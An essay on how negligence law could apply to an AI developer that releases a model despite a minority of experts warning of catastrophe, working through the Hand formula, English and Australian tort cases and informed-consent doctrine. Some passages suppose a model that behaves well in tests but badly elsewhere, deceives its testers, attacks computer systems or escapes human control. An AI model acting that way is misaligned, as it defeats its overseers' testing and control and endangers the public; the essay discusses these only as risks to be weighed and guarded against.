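Developers would struggle to claim that nobody warned them, since many of their own employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If companies' own acknowledgements help make serious misuse foreseeable, as van der Merwe and colleagues expect, they should do the same for loss of control. A court might well spend little time on whether the developer could foresee the general danger, and most of its time on whether the developer could foresee the danger from the particular model and what the developer should have done.

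Internal evidence is more damaging when it comes from people whose job includes the subject. The courts in *Baker* relied on documents of this kind. Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer had strongly recommended ear protection between 85 and 90 decibels, and a department at Pretty Polly had drawn up a table of the percentage of workers at risk. A report by a developer's safety team on the model in question would carry similar weight. An engineer's pessimistic remark at lunch would not, and a senior researcher's personal estimate of the risk from AI over the next decade would fall somewhere in between.

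Courtaulds' lobbying also counted against it. The company had opposed a European limit of 85 decibels because of the cost, without arguing that such noise was harmless. The trial judge inferred from this that it knew the facts. A developer that opposes a safety rule only because it would help foreign competitors might create the same kind of evidence.

If one developer reports that its model behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere, its competitors ought to know about it, because *Stokes* requires them to keep reasonably abreast of developing knowledge. They would then have reason to check their own models for the same behaviour. A company that discovers such behaviour and keeps it secret has actual knowledge that its competitors lack, and may have to take greater precautions than they do. The trial judge in *Baker* admitted that it was unattractive for a conscientious employer to be worse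 off than an ignorant one, and holding better-informed companies to a higher standard also gives them less reason to look for risks.

### Whether every alarm would create liability

One objection is that if one scientist's telephone call can make a risk foreseeable, developers will be liable for ignoring any warning. People have warned that AI will cause unemployment, war, epidemics and human extinction, often giving dates. After any accident, a claimant could find someone in this literature who had predicted it.

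A negligence claimant must prove more than foreseeability. The department in the growth hormone case knew of the risk to existing patients as well as new ones, but the court accepted that doctors could have continued treating the existing patients. Average employers in *Baker* knew for years that some workers might lose their hearing, but were not liable. A developer can likewise investigate a warning, find it unconvincing and release its model without being negligent, even if the warning later proves correct.

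A developer also doesn't have to investigate every warning in the same depth. It can dismiss a warning in an afternoon if the warning rests on a misunderstanding of how the model works. A warning deserves more effort if it comes from someone competent, describes how the harm would happen and suggests a way to check. Dickinson's warning met all three conditions. A developer that receives hundreds of warnings a month needs a sensible way to sort them, and a court should judge that system by how it handled all of them, not only the one that came true.

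The objection is stronger against Tesauro's version of product liability, because reasonable investigation does not restore the defence. A developer could examine an isolated opinion carefully, reject it for good reasons and still have to pay if its product proved defective. That may be a fair way to divide the cost of accidents between a company and its victims, but the developer's liability under the directive would be weak evidence that it should have heeded the minority before release.

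## Weighing a small chance of very large harm

Once a developer has investigated a warning and can neither confirm it nor explain it away, it has to decide how much to spend guarding against a danger that may not exist. American courts and scholars often approach such decisions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), fifteen years after he decided *The T.J. Hooper*.

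### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944, two men from a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the lines that moored a barge, the *Anna C*, to a pier. The lines soon gave way, and the wind and tide carried off the *Anna C* and five other barges. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had no good excuse. If he had been aboard, he would have found the damage, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

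Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended, which would reduce the damages it could recover. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

For example, a 1 in 10 chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $500, so it would be careless not to spend $100 to prevent it.

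Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded, the January days were short and wartime traffic kept crews constantly moving barges in a hurry. He weighed these risks against an attendant's need to go ashore sometimes. He held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being absent. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists the formula's three factors, although American juries seldom hear the formula.

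As Hand wrote it, the formula fits a precaution that removes a risk entirely. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so a court should compare the burden with the reduction:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it. Hand reasoned similarly that the attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking adrift, because the men from the tug would have ignored his protests, but could have stopped the *Anna C* from sinking. The Second Circuit therefore let the owner recover all of its loss from the collision but only two thirds of its loss from the sinking. Likewise, a claimant cannot multiply the whole chance of an AI catastrophe by the number of deaths and compare the result with the cost of a test that would prevent few of them.

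### Three leading cases on the size of a risk

English judges weigh similar factors, usually without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords considered the case of Miss Stone, who was hit by a cricket ball while standing in the road outside her house. The ball had travelled almost 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. Lord Porter cited evidence that about six balls had reached the road in 38 years. The judges held that the club was not negligent, even though it knew this could happen again, because the chance of a ball hitting anyone was so small. Lord Reid thought the case was close to the borderline and would have decided it differently if the risk had been anything more than extremely small.

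The harm was worse in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), which reached the House of Lords. Edward Paris, a garage hand already blind in one eye, was hammering a bolt when a splinter of metal flew into his good eye. His employer had not given him goggles. Mechanics did not usually wear them for this work, and one witness had never seen it done in 37 years. The Court of Appeal thought that a worker's disability was relevant if it made an injury more likely, but not if it only made the injury more serious. The House of Lords disagreed and found the council negligent. According to the case summary *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, the council would not have breached its duty to a man with two good eyes. Even Lord Simonds, who dissented because working without goggles was so common, agreed that the gravity of the injury mattered.

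The precaution cost nothing in the third case, an appeal from New South Wales that the Privy Council decided in 1966. *The Wagon Mound No.2* describes how a ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour because someone had failed to close a valve. Sparks from welding set the oil alight, and the fire destroyed boats and a wharf. The ship's engineer ought to have known that such oil could catch fire on water, though only in very exceptional circumstances. Lord Reid said that a reasonable person would not ignore this risk "when it was so easy to prevent it". *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)* reproduces another passage, in which he said that a reasonable person neglects a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. The company that had chartered the ship had no such reason, since discharging the oil was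 an offence and lost the company money.

*Bolton* is therefore a poor precedent for a developer that wants to ignore every improbable disaster. In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), another cricket-ball case, Mr Justice Stewart of the High Court quoted a textbook's warning that it is not always reasonable to disregard a low likelihood of harm. A court must also consider how severe it would be and what the precautions would cost.

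Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to the Hand formula. In *The refreshing SCC*, a message to other tort scholars, Wright (2008) reads *Bolton* and *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* as creating two rules. Under the first, someone who exposes others to a substantial risk is negligent whatever it would have cost to avoid, unless the risk benefits the people who bear it. Under the second, cost is an excuse only if the risk is real but not substantial. In the same exchange, Robert Stevens calls Hand's test "nonsense" but accepts that severity and cost affect how likely an injury must be before a defendant has to guard against it. The Australian decision in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980) is closer to Hand. Mr Justice Mason listed the magnitude and probability of the risk alongside the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of reducing it.

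Under Wright's reading, much would depend on which experts the court believed. A 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people is surely a substantial risk, so the developer in the invented example would be negligent no matter how much the testing cost. A court might instead class a 1 in 100,000 chance as real but not substantial, and $500 million is certainly a considerable expense. The developer could not play down the risk by arguing that any one person was very unlikely to be killed, because the judges in *Bolton* considered the chance that a ball would hit anyone in the road, not just Miss Stone.

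### The invented example in numbers

Applying the Hand formula to the example requires a monetary value for a life. Economists derive one from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. American regulators use figures of roughly this size to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. At $10 million a life, an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion.

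The delay and testing would cut the risk by a tenth, so their value depends on how large the risk is to begin with:

| Estimate used | Chance of the accident | Reduction from testing | Lives saved on average | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 experts' | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $10 million |
| The 20 experts' | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| Average of all 100 | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 5,000 | About 200 | About $2 billion |

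If the 80 are right, the developer would spend $500 million to save one life on average, which the Hand formula does not require. If every expert's estimate gets equal weight, the chance of an accident is about 0.2%, and the testing is worth four times its cost.

The developer need not accept equal weighting to reach the same conclusion. Testing is worth $500 million once the chance of an accident reaches 1 in 2,000. If *w* is the weight on the 20 experts' estimate, the average reaches that level when

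*w* × 1/100 + (1 − *w*) × 1/100,000 = 1/2,000

The solution is about 4.9%. With equal weights, it would take five worried experts out of 100 to justify the testing.

The 20 experts' estimates account for more than 99% of the average risk. If the other 80 changed their estimate from 1 in 100,000 to zero, the value of testing would fall by only $8 million. So when the possible harm is this large, the majority has to give reasons for putting very little weight on the minority's estimate, because becoming more confident in its own estimate would not settle the matter.

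The result is sensitive to the other assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one figure in the original example.

| Change to the example | Value of testing with equal weights | Weight the 20 experts' estimate needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | 4.9% |
| Testing costs $50 million | $2 billion | 0.4% |
| Testing costs $5 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| Testing removes half the risk | $10 billion | 0.9% |
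| Testing removes a hundredth of the risk | $200 million | 50% |
| The 20 say 1 in 10 | $20 billion | 0.5% |
| The 20 say 1 in 1,000 | $208 million | 49% |
| The 20 say 1 in 10,000 | $28 million | No weight is enough |

A developer that doubts the minority can therefore defend itself by showing that the testing would achieve little, or that a more careful version of the minority's own argument leads to a lower figure. Whether the testing would work deserves particular attention, because warnings often address the risk but not the remedy. If the testing would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the developer could give all 100 estimates equal weight and still reasonably decline to pay for it.

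These calculations matter most where a court applies the ordinary standard of reasonable care. Under *Bolam*, a judge would not average the experts' estimates, but the figures could help show that a supporting expert had never compared the risks and benefits.

### How to combine the estimates

The $2 billion figure depends on taking an ordinary average of the experts' estimates. The median expert puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, which makes the testing worth only $10 million. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, gives about 1 in 25,000 and a value of $40 million. A developer that used the median or the geometric mean would not pay for the testing.

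The best method depends on why the experts disagree. If 100 people estimate the same quantity with random errors, some too high and some too low by a factor of ten, a geometric mean is sensible because it stops a few wild overestimates from dominating the result. Forecasters often use a version of it for this reason. But suppose the experts disagree because one group thinks the model is deceiving its testers and the other thinks it is not. One group is wrong, and neither believes the compromise estimate of 1 in 25,000. The developer should then take an ordinary average, weighting each group's estimate by how likely that group is to be right.

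Another defect of the geometric mean is that it falls to zero if one expert in 100 says that an accident is impossible, whatever the other 99 think. The ordinary average is vulnerable to alarmists, since one expert in 100 who is certain of disaster raises it to at least 1%.

The developer should also base the weights on how likely each side's reasons are to be correct, not on how many experts hold each view. It might reasonably give the 20 experts in the minority far less than 20% of the weight, or far more. Because of the break-even figure, it doesn't need a precise weight. It only has to decide whether there is more than about a 1 in 20 chance that the minority is right.

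The court must decide how a reasonable developer would have acted before the release, when nobody knew which group was right. Reasonable people do not treat everything with a probability below 50% as false, which is why a hiker doesn't eat a mushroom that is only probably harmless. A developer's lawyers might object that civil courts decide facts on the balance of probabilities, so if the 80 are more likely to be right, the court should treat the risk as 1 in 100,000 and ignore the other estimate. But a reasonable developer would not have ignored that estimate when deciding whether to release.

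Even a unanimous majority should allow for its own mistakes. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using safety assessments of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their main example. When an argument implies that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument contains an error may be much larger than the probability it yields. The error could be in the underlying theory, in the model built on it or in the calculations. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

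P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the 80 experts' reasoning is unsound, and that if it is, the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall chance of an accident is then about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the 80 experts' estimate. The testing would be worth about $110 million, enough to justify a cheaper programme but not the full one.

The same correction hardly changes the minority's estimate. If there is a 10% chance that their reasoning is unsound, in which case the true risk is 1 in 100,000, their estimate falls only from 1% to 0.9%. Doubt about one's own reasoning therefore raises very low estimates proportionally much more than it reduces high ones.

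It is difficult to estimate the risk if the reassuring argument fails, because an error in a safety case does not mean that the model is dangerous. The 80 experts may also have already allowed for their own fallibility, in which case correcting for it again would count it twice. A court could ask them whether their figures include it.

### Whether the probabilities are only guesses

A sceptic may say that this arithmetic is spurious because nobody can distinguish a 1 in 100 chance of an unprecedented accident from a 1 in 100,000 chance. Hand partly shared this concern. He wrote in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that the factors cannot in practice be quantified, and that the law leaves the choice between them to a jury because the jury is likely to follow common standards.

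But a developer that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it, and that decision implies an estimate. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, proposed dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability that would make the spending reasonable. A developer that refuses to spend $500 million to cut the risk of a $10 trillion accident by a tenth is acting as though the chance of that accident is below 1 in 2,000. It may be right, but it should be able to explain why the chance is that low.

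Working backwards can also help the developer, because the 80 experts only have to defend the claim that the risk is below 1 in 2,000. At that level, fifty times their estimate of 1 in 100,000, the testing would still be just justified. Evidence about how the model behaves might be good enough to support that claim, though it may be impossible to defend the estimate itself.

If experts cannot give even a rough range, the formula is of little use. One alternative, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. Sunstein thinks this can be reasonable when the worst outcome is catastrophic, but not if avoiding it would require very large sacrifices. For most risks he prefers to weigh probabilities and consequences, sometimes with an extra margin of safety against catastrophe, much as people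 pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. He also notes that losing many people at once can do more damage than the same number of separate deaths, because it can destroy the institutions that survivors rely on. In the invented example, this would make $10 trillion too low.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying probability by harm can produce absurd results. At $10 million a life, the death of everyone on Earth would cost about $80 quadrillion. Someone who claimed, without evidence, that a new spreadsheet program had a one in a billion chance of causing this could demand $80 million of precautions. They could demand almost anything by naming a larger loss, such as the loss of all future generations.

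Lord Reid's legal requirement of a real risk is a partial answer, because it excludes dangers that any sensible person would dismiss as far-fetched. A claimant should have to describe how the harm could happen and offer some evidence for it before anyone multiplies its probability by the number of victims. The requirement cannot depend on probability alone, because well-supported risks are sometimes very small. Engineers have good evidence for some failure rates of one in a million, and an airline would be careless to ignore a one-in-a-million fault that it could fix for a few dollars.

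Precautions can also carry a small chance of terrible consequences. Delaying a model might, for example, have a minuscule chance of delaying a cure for the next pandemic. Sunstein's main criticism of strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which people must avoid an activity until someone proves it safe, is that they rule out the precautions as well as the activity. Anyone who counts every far-fetched disaster the activity might cause must do the same for the precautions, and the speculative figures then provide little guidance.

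In the invented example, the 20 experts put the chance at 1 in 100, and the testing is worth paying for at anything above 1 in 2,000, so the case for testing does not rely on tiny probabilities. If the majority's much smaller figure is used instead, the formula favours the developer, even though a million people could die.

### Benefits lost through delay

The $500 million in the example is the cost to the developer, but a delay can also harm people who would have used the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI development produces benefits that the developer does not capture, so liability could discourage conduct that does the public more good than harm. They consider this danger greater under strict liability than under negligence, which can take the benefits into account.

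A court should therefore add the public's losses to the burden of the precaution. If the majority's and minority's estimates get equal weight, the testing is worth about $1.5 billion more than it costs the developer. That margin would disappear if the delay postponed a medical treatment and about 150 people died as a result. If the public instead lost $1 billion, the testing would still be worthwhile at equal weights. However, the minority's estimate would need about 15% of the weight to justify the testing, rather than 4.9%.

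Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which the High Court set out in *Lewis*, lets an English judge consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent a desirable activity or discourage people from taking part in it. The section didn't help the council in *Lewis*, because the council was accused only of failing to warn. A developer would have a better argument against a precaution that required it to withhold a useful model for months.

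Developers can easily exaggerate these losses. A three-month delay deprives the public of only about three months of benefits, many of which existing models may already provide. The developer may also be able to give doctors or scientists early access while it tests the general release. It should not count lost sales if customers buy a similar product elsewhere, because those sales go to another company. The developer also has to show that the benefits are likely, and it cannot reasonably demand precise evidence of the danger while relying on guesses about benefits such as a cure.

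Wright would excuse a substantial risk only if taking it benefits the people exposed to it, directly or indirectly. A higher share price would not meet that condition, but a better medicine might if those people could obtain it.

### Less careful rivals

Developers often argue that if they wait, a less careful rival will go first. This argument works only if the delay makes the rival more dangerous. Suppose the rival will release its model on the same day whatever the developer does. The rival's model then creates the same risk in either case, and testing still removes a tenth of the risk from the developer's model, so the rival's release doesn't justify skipping the testing.

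The argument against delay succeeds if the delay would cause a release that otherwise would not happen. Suppose testing removes a tenth of the risk from the developer's model, but the delay creates a 10% chance that a rival will release an additional, equally dangerous model. The delay then adds as much risk as the testing removes, so it achieves nothing. This holds whichever experts are right about the size of the danger. If the rival's model would be twice as dangerous, a 5% chance of its release is enough to cancel the benefit of testing.

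A court should expect evidence for a prediction like this, such as a rival's announced plans or its response to previous delays. The court should also consider whether the developer could run the tests before the rival was ready, or persuade the rival to run them too. The developer has a motive to believe that it is the more careful company, and if every developer believed this, all of them could skip the tests and blame each other.

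The argument from competition is weaker when the rival has the same legal duty. If American courts required both companies to run the tests, neither would gain much by skipping them. The duty might not reach a competitor in China, so a developer whose closest rival was there would have a stronger case. Even then, the argument would only justify dropping precautions that would make the developer fall behind, which excludes monitoring that would not delay the release.

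### Cheap precautions and giving up a model

The strength of the minority's case depends on what it wants the developer to do. On the majority's own estimate, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk is worth up to $10 million. If better monitoring would do this for $5 million, the developer should pay for it even if it is certain the 20 experts are wrong. The minority's estimate affects the decision when the same reduction costs more than $10 million. With equal weights, it can justify spending up to about $2 billion.

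Abandoning the model would remove the whole risk. That is worth $100 million on the majority's estimate, $20 billion with equal weights and $100 billion on the minority's. The developer would have to compare these figures with the model's likely benefits to its users, the public and the company. A leading model could plausibly be worth more than $20 billion, so equal weighting, which clearly supports testing, may not support abandoning the model.

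English judges do not rule out requiring people to abandon a risky activity. Lord Reid said in *Bolton* that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Someone who fully accepted the 20 experts' estimate would reach a similar conclusion about the model and consider the $500 million programme far too little, because even after testing the model would have a 0.9% chance of killing a million people.

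The choice of precaution also affects whether a claimant can prove causation. Testing that cuts the risk by a tenth would prevent only about one such accident in ten. The developer could therefore admit that it should have tested the model and still argue that the accident would probably have happened anyway. To rebut this, the claimant would need evidence that the tests would have found the fault that caused the accident. The claimant could instead argue that the developer should have withheld the model, which would have prevented any accident that resulted from its release, but would then have to persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have given up the model altogether.

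## Whether people exposed to the risk must be told of the dispute

A developer can apply the Hand formula without asking the people at risk whether they accept the danger. Doctors once had similar freedom to decide which risks to mention, and *Bolam* protected them if a responsible body of colleagues would also have kept quiet. British and Australian courts no longer leave that decision to the medical profession.

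### The patient's own values

The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first child. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and in 9% to 10% of their vaginal deliveries the baby's shoulders get stuck. Doctors can usually free the baby, but the emergency can injure the mother. It also carries a risk of about 1 in 500 of nerve damage to the baby's arm and a risk below 1 in 1,000 of cerebral palsy or death.

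Mrs Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dr Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention the risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. She testified that she thought serious harm very unlikely, that any diabetic woman who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, and that caesareans were "not in the maternal interests". The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was short of oxygen for twelve minutes, which caused cerebral palsy. He also lost the use of an arm. A planned caesarean would have prevented both injuries.

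Two Scottish courts rejected the claim. Experts had testified that it was reasonable not to mention such a small chance of grave injury, and in *Sidaway* (1985) the House of Lords had largely kept the professional practice test for medical advice. The Scottish courts also thought it mattered that Mrs Montgomery had expressed worry without asking about specific risks. The UK Supreme Court found this illogical, because the patients who know least about the risks are less able to ask about them.

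All seven judges found for Mrs Montgomery. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed accepted that doctors are the experts on a treatment's risks, but said it did not follow that doctors should decide which risks a patient hears about. Her choice depends partly on her own values, such as whether she would endure pain to live longer. They added that applying *Bolam* to advice would protect differences in doctors' respect for their patients, rather than differences between schools of medical science. Lady Hale thought that McLellan's view of caesareans looked more like a belief that vaginal delivery was morally preferable than a purely medical judgment.

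A doctor must therefore take reasonable care to ensure that a patient knows of any material risk in the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A *material risk* is one that "a reasonable person in the patient's position" would probably consider significant, or that the doctor knows or ought to know this particular patient would. The court decides whether a risk is material, and must consider how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much she wants the benefit, and what alternatives she has, as well as the risk's probability. A doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not just to stop her making what the doctor considers a bad choice. The judges conceded that abandoning *Bolam* for advice would make lawsuits less predictable, but thought this tolerable as a consequence of protecting patients.

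### Very small and disputed risks

The part of the test about the particular patient comes from the High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since childhood. Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, told her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore much of its sight. He did not mention sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye that followed about 1 in 14,000 such operations. Whitaker developed it and lost the sight in her good eye.

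In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), Whitaker had questioned her surgeon, Rogers, "incessantly" about complications and had asked whether something could be put over her good eye during surgery, but she never asked whether operating on one eye could harm the other. Reputable doctors disagreed in their testimony about whether they would have warned her. The court found Rogers negligent, even though the risk was smaller than the 1 in 10,000 risk that Bolam was not warned about. In *Rosenberg v Percival* (2001), a judge of the High Court of Australia added that professional opinion may sometimes be the only sensible basis for a decision, but that the court is still responsible for deciding what the duty requires.

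In *Rogers*, the experts disagreed about whether to mention a risk whose size they broadly knew. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Webster (A Child) v Burton Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) is closer to the dispute over AI, because the evidence for the risk was weak. A scan in November 2002 showed that Heather Butler's baby was small and that she had too much amniotic fluid. A few studies linked this rare combination to a higher risk of the baby dying before or around birth, but they covered very few cases. Her consultant overlooked the combination and let the pregnancy run past her due date, 27 December. The baby suffered a brain injury in early January.

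The trial judge, who decided the case before *Montgomery*, found for the hospital because a body of consultants would have waited despite the studies. The Court of Appeal reversed him. It held that the consultant should have told Ms Butler about the "emerging but recent and incomplete material" on the risk of waiting, and that she would then have chosen to have labour induced on her due date, even if he had also explained the arguments against it. The court stressed that the facts were unusual, but the case is good authority that a doctor may have to tell a patient about evidence that many competent doctors would not act on.

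Doctors do not have to disclose every possible danger. In *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018), a woman with chronic pain after a hysterectomy complained that nobody had warned her of it. Her claim failed partly because gynaecologists in 2008 did not understand the risk well enough to have a duty to mention it. Under the Court of Appeal's two-stage test, professional opinion determines which risks the doctor should have known about, and the court then decides which of those were material. The first stage could therefore excuse a doctor from passing on a minority's warning if responsible experts denied that the danger existed.

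### Alternatives that a doctor has rejected

The UK Supreme Court established in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that the duty to mention alternatives is much weaker. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital with chest pains and had fluid around his heart. Dr Labinjoh, a cardiologist, considered an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen inappropriate because there was no clear diagnosis and he told her he was not in pain. She did not discuss it with him. He went home and died of a cardiac arrest the next day.

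One expert testified that doctors usually prescribed the drug even to patients without pain, to reduce the fluid. Another saw no benefit in it for such patients and noted that McCulloch's stomach problems were a reason to avoid it. McCulloch's family argued that the court, rather than the medical profession, should decide whether the drug was a reasonable alternative.

The judges unanimously disagreed. They imagined a condition with ten possible treatments, each supported by a responsible body of opinion. If the doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body agrees with her, she need not mention the other six, even if she knows that other responsible doctors would recommend one of them. But she must describe all four, and also the option of no treatment if that is reasonable.

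The judges reasoned that choosing suitable treatments is a matter of medical skill. They worried that a broader duty to inform would make doctors raise treatments they thought unsuitable, overwhelm patients with information, and encourage doctors to list everything for fear of a lawsuit. The family's lawyer objected that letting doctors decide which treatments to mention would undermine the patient's right to choose. The objection has some force, since patients can't choose an option they have never heard of, but the decision is binding.

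### What each duty would mean for a developer

Suppose a court treated the developer in the invented example as a doctor and the people exposed to its model as patients. The developer would have to disclose a material risk of an accident even if all 80 unworried experts thought this unnecessary. It could not easily deny that the risk was known, because the 80 also accept that an accident is possible. *Webster* suggests that it should disclose the 20 experts' higher estimate too, though it could explain why it preferred the lower one.

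Whether the risk is material depends partly on who might die. If the million victims could be anyone on Earth, one person's chance of being among them is about 1 in 800,000 on the minority's estimate and 1 in 800 million on the majority's. Both are far below the 1 in 14,000 in *Rogers*. If the accident would instead kill everyone in a single city of a million people, each resident's risk is 1 in 100 on the minority's estimate. Most people would care about a 1% chance of a million deaths even if they didn't expect to be among the dead, but courts designed the materiality test for risks to the patient herself.

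Under *McCulloch*, the developer could stay silent about delay and further testing if it reasonably ruled them out and a responsible body of experts agreed, even if it knew that the 20 recommended them. But the 80's support for the release would not be enough to show that agreement. An expert who thinks it proper to release the model now may also think it reasonable to wait, in which case delay is a reasonable option and the developer would have to describe it.

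A minority would therefore gain more from this area of law by explaining a danger than by proposing a remedy. Under the Hand formula, by contrast, a cheap and effective remedy is often its best argument.

### The argument from consent

A broader argument starts from the idea behind *Montgomery* that people should not have to leave decisions about their own safety entirely to experts:

1. People who bear a serious risk should have a say in whether someone takes it.
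2. The public bears most of the risk of an AI catastrophe.
3. How much of that risk is worth accepting depends partly on values, and experts on AI have no special authority over those.

It follows that a developer's experts should not decide alone.

The first premise is law only within certain relationships. One English judge has applied *Montgomery*'s reasoning outside medicine, in *O'Hare & Ors v Coutts & Co* (2016), where a wealthy couple sued their private bank over investments it had recommended. Mr Justice Kerr used *Bolam* to judge whether the investments were suitable, but not to judge how much the bank had to explain about their risks. The expert evidence showed little agreement in the industry about how advisers should handle a client's appetite for risk, and he did not think the explanation should depend on the individual adviser's attitude. Barclay's *Moving on from Bolam* describes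 this as the first such decision outside medicine. The couple lost, and Gatehouse Chambers' *Mr Les O'Hare & Mrs Janet O'Hare v Coutts & Co* (2017) classes the judge's remarks as obiter, meaning not binding on later courts.

The bank was still advising its own clients. For strangers, the first premise is an ethical claim. The law usually protects them by requiring reasonable care rather than their consent. Drivers, for example, do not ask pedestrians for permission. But most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it, and many impose the same danger on others. Only a few companies can create the risks of the most capable AI models, so the ethical case for giving outsiders a say is stronger than it is for driving.

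The second premise is factual and largely right. A catastrophe could kill a company's staff too, but there are far more people outside the company, and they have less influence over its decisions and a smaller share of its profits. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, the people most vulnerable to AI's risks were not those the experts held primarily responsible for preventing them. According to the study, relying on developers' voluntary action is insufficient, but a division between those at risk and those responsible for protecting them is normal in aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for protecting the public. The premise therefore supports outside control of developers at least as well as it supports asking each person for consent.

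The third premise is true of only part of the decision. The 80 and the 20 disagree about the chance of an accident, which is a factual question. The public's values cannot settle factual questions such as whether a model is deceiving its testers. Values matter once the experts have done what they can and still disagree, because someone must then decide how much to give up for protection. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed similarly distinguished identifying a risk from deciding whether to run it.

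A developer that took the argument seriously would have to accept the public's answer, whichever side it favoured. If the public heard both sides fairly, it might want the model released at once. Someone with an incurable illness, for example, could reasonably accept a higher risk than a healthy parent would, in the hope that the model would speed up medical research.

### Why a bystander is not a patient

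A patient meets her doctor, can ask questions and can refuse treatment. People exposed to a powerful AI model have no such meeting, and an announcement on a company's website would be a poor substitute. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding" patients with technical information or routinely asking them to sign a form.

Bystanders also can't refuse the risk individually. Mrs Montgomery could have chosen a caesarean without stopping another woman from choosing a vaginal birth. But if a developer releases a model that might escape human control, even to only a few people, everyone is exposed to the danger. If release required everyone's consent, any one person could stop it. Delay would not have everyone's consent either, since the patients hoping for a cure never agreed to wait, so whoever decides has to overrule some people.

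A claimant who complains that nobody told her of a risk must normally show that she would have avoided the injury if she had been told. Mrs Montgomery and Ms Butler could both show this. Someone who died in an AI catastrophe could seldom have escaped it by reading about the 20 experts, so a claim based only on the developer's silence would probably fail even if the developer had a duty to speak.

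The claim would be stronger if the victim could have acted on the warning. A hospital that knew a new model might attack computer systems could fix weaknesses in its own systems or disconnect the most important ones. A business customer could refuse to give the model access to its machinery. Anthropic reached some people in this position when it gave early access to a model in April 2026.

The Australian judges in *Rogers* also separated consent from negligence. A patient validly consents to an operation if she understands in broad terms what the surgeon will do, and a surgeon who operates without that consent commits a trespass. Failing to mention a risk is a matter of negligence, and the judges thought the phrase "informed consent" tended to confuse the two. So "we never consented to this" is a moral complaint against a developer and is not by itself a negligence claim.

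### Substitutes for individual consent

A developer could publish the minority's warning, and its own reasons for rejecting it, before the release. Some statutes require developers to publish safety plans, but the cases on medical advice give no one a right to a public account of a dispute between experts. A useful account would briefly describe what the critics fear, how likely they think it is, what evidence the developer relies on, and what finding would change the developer's mind. The critics should be able to correct how it describes their view.

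Publication would let outside experts look for mistakes while the developer could still act on them. In the growth hormone case, officials kept the warning from the clinicians who could best have weighed it against the benefits of treatment. But the details of a warning might teach someone how to misuse the model, so the developer may have to keep part of it confidential. Staff may also stop putting their doubts in writing if they expect the developer to publish them, and the developer's lawyers may worry that publishing a warning proves it knew of the danger. The lawyers' worry is weak if the developer already has the warning in its files, because a claimant would probably obtain it anyway.

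Independent review handles confidential material better. Reviewers who do not profit from the release could examine the model, question both groups of experts and report on whether the developer had answered the minority. The developer should not be able to pick only reviewers who agree with it. But independence gives reviewers no special authority over values. Scientists who can estimate that the risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 may be no more qualified than anyone else to judge whether the public should accept it.

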